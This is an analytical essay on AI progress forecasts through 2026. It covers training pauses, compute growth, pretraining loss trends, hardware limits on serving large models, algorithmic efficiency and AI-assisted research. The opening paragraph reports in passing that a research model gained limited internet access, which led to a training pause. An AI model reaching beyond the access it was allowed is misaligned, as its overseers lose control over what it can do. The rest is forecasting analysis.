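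OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

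These pauses are too short to change the forecasts much. If training compute grows 2.8-fold a year, the average in the outside projection, a six-week delay leaves a developer with about 11% less compute at any given date and postpones a thousandfold increase by six weeks. Suppliers keep building datacenters during the pause, so the developer may even start training with more chips than it would have had without the delay. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, modeled the effect on dangerous capabilities. In its December response to Amodei, it estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone them by a median of 2 to 3 days.

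A coordinated slowdown could have a much larger effect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination, and Altman has said that society may need time to adapt to new capabilities. Epoch AI lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend before 2030. None of the five forecasts includes such an agreement, so their dates depend on companies continuing to build as fast as they can afford to.

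## Whether AI progress depends on clusters not yet built

If AI improves mainly because developers train larger models, construction schedules also set the pace of AI progress. People who hold this view reason from three premises:

1. Larger training runs produce much of the gain in what models can do.
2. The next large increase in training compute needs clusters that aren't running yet.
3. Models come out a year or more after the hardware they need.

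They conclude that if progress seems to stall before the new clusters have produced any models, the stall is only weak evidence against scaling, because nobody has tried the larger run yet. They also conclude that if AI still lacks some key ability, such as doing AI research on its own, when growth in compute slows, it becomes less likely to gain that ability in any given year from then on.

Suppose an ability appears once training compute passes an unknown threshold, and each tenfold increase has a 10% chance of passing it. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers cover 0.7 of a tenfold increase annually, so the chance is about 7% a year. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, which better chips alone would provide, the chance would fall to about 1.5% a year and stay there.

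People who use this reasoning carelessly can excuse any disappointing result, because a larger cluster is always under construction. The years from 2024 to 2026 are a fairer test, because people argued about clusters that developers later finished and used.

### Did progress stall in 2024?

In autumn 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead. Transformer recalls reports that companies were no longer getting enough in return for larger pretraining runs. Some replied at the time that nobody had released a model trained with much more compute than GPT-4, because the first clusters of 100,000 H100s were just starting up.

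Models trained on those clusters soon appeared, but the first results did not strengthen the case for scaling. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Nesov, who forecast the slowdown after 2028, argued that people should have expected a smaller improvement, because GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. OpenAI had also released it without the new reinforcement learning. On this account, the first models to combine a larger pretraining run with full reinforcement learning were probably Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. Neither company has published the training compute, so this is a guess.

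OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is better evidence. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%.

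OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI matched GPT-4.5's score with GPT-5.5 and then passed it, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). This fits the argument well, because loss stayed flat while OpenAI's main models stayed about the same size and fell when it used more compute. GPT-4.5 predicted text better even though it disappointed its users.

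The evidence is weaker for a delay of a year or more between hardware and models. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 five months later. If Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 relied on hardware from 2024, their developers took about a year to release them. The delay therefore seems closer to half a year for a company in a hurry, and longer for one that adds a lot of reinforcement learning or has to wait for hardware to run the model.

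The bigger problem for the argument is that AI abilities did not stall. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was based on a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Todd notes the irony in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024, the same year people said pretraining was hitting a wall.

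So the pause in larger training runs was poor evidence that larger runs don't work. But models improved faster during the pause than before it, which makes it less likely that larger runs account for most of the improvement.

### What Ord and Nesov disagree about

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, is one of the best-known people to argue that pretraining has become less important. When a reader cited Nesov against him, Ord replied that the disagreement was smaller than it seemed, because people use "scaling" to mean three different things.

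Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as compute grows. Ord thinks they may well still hold, without even a bend in the curve, and says this is mainly what Nesov is defending. The laws don't fail just because developers lack the compute to test them further.

Ord estimated that growth in the training compute of companies' leading models had slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold. He pointed out that almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had only about twice its training compute. His estimate doesn't really conflict with Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year, because Epoch AI tracked the largest training runs and Ord looked at the models companies relied on.

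Ord thinks the practical value of scaling, meaning what users gain from each tenfold increase, has fallen too, possibly because developers had already trained on all the books and had only less useful text left to add. He cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew, and xAI's largest model, which used even more compute but ranked only about fifth. He estimated that pretraining was contributing about half as much to AI progress as it had before GPT-4.

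Ord limited his claim to adding more chips. He counts more efficient ways to pretrain a model as progress from research. He also acknowledged that the slump might be temporary.

Nesov's side and Ord still disagree about what to conclude from some models being too expensive to run. Nesov's side attributes this to a temporary shortage of suitable hardware, which isn't evidence about the value of larger models. Ord considers it part of the reason pretraining stalled. Both views could be right about 2024 and 2025, but they lead to different expectations for later years. If hardware was the obstacle, larger models should become useful as soon as the new racks arrive.

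The events of 2026 favor Nesov's view on growth in compute, since OpenAI went from an estimated 5e25 FLOP for GPT-5 to perhaps 1.6e27 for GPT-6 Astra in 13 months. It is less clear how much the added compute increased practical value. OpenAI's recent models are much more useful than GPT-4.5 was, but they also had far more reinforcement learning and better methods.

### Models that are too large to serve

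A developer needs suitable hardware to run a model as well as to train it. The chips read the model's active parameters from memory for each token they generate. A sparse model uses different parameters for different tokens, so all its parameters have to be in fast memory. At 8 bits each, a trillion parameters take one terabyte (TB), and every user's conversation needs more memory on top of that.

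If a model doesn't fit in one group of closely linked chips, the developer has to split it across several groups. Data moves much more slowly between groups than within them, so the model answers more slowly or costs more to run. New systems can fit considerably larger models in one group.

| System | Fast memory in one linked group |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 8 chips | 0.6 TB |
| Nvidia B200, 8 chips | 1.4 TB |
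| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB |
| Google TPU v6e | 8 TB |
| Nvidia GB200, 72 chips | 14 TB |
| Google TPU v7, 256 chips | 50 TB |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 150 TB |

OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's size, but a model with five trillion parameters would have needed eight of the H100 servers that were common in early 2025. It would fit in one 72-chip GB200 rack with 9 TB of memory to spare. Nvidia introduced these racks in 2024, but companies didn't have enough of them to serve hundreds of millions of users until 2026.

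The same shortage holds back reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts. This gave OpenAI another reason to build GPT-5 on a smaller model. An outside analysis from late 2025 predicted that OpenAI would keep a small flagship until it had enough of the new racks, in mid to late 2026. That is roughly what happened with Astra, released in September 2026.

Developers can work around memory limits, though, by spreading a model across many GPUs. DeepSeek reported serving its V3 model on groups of at least 320 GPUs in 40 servers, which would have about 25.6 TB of memory in total if each GPU had 80 GB. With good software, a developer can serve a large sparse model on older hardware, at least when the developer has enough users to keep all those chips busy.

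The limit will matter again for the next generation. The 2028 model in the earlier example, trained with 2e28 FLOP, has about 240 trillion parameters. At 8 bits, it would not fit into any system in the table. At 4 bits, it would take up 120 TB, leaving only 30 TB of a Rubin Ultra system for users' conversations. Nvidia plans to release that system in 2027, but the same outside analysis expects most installations in late 2028 or 2029. A developer could therefore finish training such a model in 2028 and still have to restrict access to it for a year.

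### How much models improve without larger runs

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run, and the comparison between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 is even clearer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

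In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores a great deal but hardly changed the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

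Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks into one score and fixes GPT-5 at 150. The scores of OpenAI's models rose at almost the same rate before and after pretraining picked up again.

| Period | OpenAI's pretraining loss | Rise in capability index | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro) | Little change | 5.1 points | 14.7 points |
| December 2025 to March 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro) | Falling | 3.5 points | 15.1 points |

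These are short periods, and each score is uncertain by a couple of points. But METR also found no break in Epoch AI's index or its own at the time when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In a research note of December 5, METR hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that OpenAI may have improved that skill at some times and its base models at others. Both indexes let models write as much as they like. Benchmarks may also be missing some recent progress, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

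Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download and calculated that, if the loss of their base models had stayed the same, their capability scores would have risen at 52% of the actual rate, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts that the figure would apply directly to the leading closed models, especially if pretraining stopped improving altogether.

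If it does carry over, about half of recent progress came with better base models. Larger runs would account for less than half, because better data and methods improve base models too.

The other half still depends on compute, however. Reinforcement learning could grow tenfold on existing clusters only because it had started small, and further increases of that size will need new clusters too. The argument that progress depends on unbuilt clusters is therefore stronger for 2027 and later than for 2024 and 2025.

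### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Techkoll reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on the method used to fit the trend. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute should give smaller and smaller improvements, so something else must have changed.

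OpenAI's data don't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. The chart plots 13 models by date, and Raschka says he would still like to see them plotted against training FLOP.

A rough calculation suggests that compute could explain most of the change. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the training compute of OpenAI's flagship grew about 1.4-fold a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, it grew about 32-fold in 13 months. Measured on a logarithmic scale, which is what matters for loss, growth sped up by a factor of

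(ln 32 ÷ 1.08 years) ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 9.5

This is within METR's range. Diminishing returns would make the effect on loss somewhat smaller. The estimate for Astra assumes a three-month run in FP8.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reaches a similar conclusion from public statements by OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements at once, and then used the chips that had become available in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be long enough for a typical large run of three to four months. gw considers this the explanation that any other has to beat.

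Anthropic's loss curve, which it published on December 4, supports this account. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The sharper change at OpenAI, which had stalled, is what one would expect if it was catching up.

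Others attribute more of the progress to better methods. A METR staff member, speaking personally and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, wrote that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from getting more out of each FLOP. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that it used little test data, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison if it didn't correct for the change.

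OpenAI's record is best read as a delayed increase in compute that arrived together with a backlog of better methods. It is good evidence that pretraining still works at ten or more times GPT-4's scale, but it gives little reason to think that methods have replaced compute as the main source of progress.

### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If AI systems can do research, progress might speed up without waiting for the next clusters. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

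Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but they have suggested other explanations for the part they can see. One blogger argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The industry's leading scores haven't accelerated twice, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

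Model size is another possible cause. Anthropic charged about five times as much for its Mythos model as for its previous model, which suggests that Mythos was much larger. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. METR had already argued against a jump with no change in growth rate. When Mythos was new, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

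The AI Futures Project gives more weight to the speed-up. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one company.

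This forecast conflicts with the claim that the next large step in AI has to wait for clusters not yet built. A model released in 2027 would have to be trained mostly on sites of about a gigawatt that are already operating or nearly finished, years before a leading company might have 10 GW or more. The forecasters could still accept that compute matters if they believe the clusters of 2026 are large enough for that step.

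### Do better methods need more compute?

The usual reply is that researchers need chips to find better methods, so algorithmic progress would slow if growth in compute slowed. How far this is true depends on what algorithmic progress consists of.

Standard estimates put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is equivalent to 2.8-fold progress a year. Epoch AI warns that such figures rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change the figures by almost a factor of ten.

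Progress looks slower in experiments with small models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 1e19 FLOP per model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

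Part of the gap could come from methods that help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that many past improvements were of this kind. Such methods save more as developers increase compute, and statistical estimates include the extra saving in algorithmic progress even though nobody has invented anything new. If compute stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too. Forethought also takes this as moderate evidence that limiting algorithms without limiting compute wouldn't work.

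Patel and Han think better model designs helped mainly by making larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable and using less memory. Their experiment couldn't measure this because all its models were small. Better data may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

How companies use their chips also suggests that research needs a lot of compute. OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments in 2024, and training Astra took only about 7% of its chips. A company limited mainly by ideas would have little reason to use so much compute to test them. But experiments can run on many smaller clusters, so the progress they produce depends much more on total capacity than on when the largest site opens.

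There is also good evidence that AI progress does not depend on clusters not yet built. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on just eight H100s. The contest produced Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that Chinese developers have since used in the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026, AI agents had contributed four recent improvements to the record. Magic also claims to have matched a large DeepSeek model with about a fiftieth of the compute. AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that much of the work on better datasets is trying things out and measuring the result, which AI could do quickly on small models.

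A simple model shows why this dispute matters for the years after 2028. Suppose progress is proportional to the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, compute contributes 59% of the total. The table shows the rate of progress, relative to this baseline, if compute grew more slowly.

| Growth in training compute a year | Efficiency still grows threefold | Efficiency slows in proportion to compute | AI doubles the pace of efficiency gains |
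|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 100% | 100% | 141% |
| 2.2× | 70% | 49% | 110% |
| 1.4× | 53% | 21% | 94% |

If algorithmic progress depended entirely on growth in compute, a slowdown in that growth to 1.4-fold a year would cut AI progress by almost four-fifths, and key abilities would become much less likely to arrive in any given year. If algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute at all, the same slowdown would roughly halve AI progress. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, to ninefold a year, the slowdown would hardly be noticeable. Evidence from the past supports something between the first two cases. METR and its critics disagree about whether AI will speed up research enough to bring about the third.

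### Observations that would refute the argument

The argument is useful only if something could count against it by a certain date. Four observations would do so.

| Observation | By | What it would refute |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces a company's best researchers after a training run of 6e27 FLOP or less | End of 2027 | The next large step needs clusters that don't exist yet |
| OpenAI's loss reaches 0.70 with much less than 5e28 FLOP | End of 2027 | Most of the improvement in base models comes from larger runs |
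| Models trained with about 2e28 FLOP are barely better than smaller ones with the same reinforcement learning | End of 2029 | Larger runs produce much of the gain in ability |
| Capability scores keep rising at the earlier rate for two years while compute grows less than twofold a year | About 2031 | Abilities become less likely once compute slows |

The thresholds of 6e27 and 2e28 FLOP come from the outside projections for 2027 and 2028. Setting the date at 2029 allows a year to build the hardware to serve the 2028 models. Until then, a disappointing year would be weak evidence against scaling, because unfinished hardware could explain it. That explanation would no longer work after 2029.

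The threshold for OpenAI's loss comes from a rough calculation. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the 76-fold increase in compute from GPT-4 to Astra should remove about 54% of the loss above the floor. If the model that scored 0.76 used about as much compute as Astra, and compute alone explains the drop of 0.15 from GPT-4, the floor is about 0.63. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would then take another 35-fold increase, to about 5.5e28 FLOP, which the outside projection doesn't reach until 2029. If better methods explain part of the earlier drop, the floor is higher, and reaching 0.70 through compute alone would take even longer. At METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year, however, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

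Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so people will also watch for that level. He published the loss figures to help companies agree on shared limits. For the test to work, OpenAI would also have to publish how much training compute each model used.
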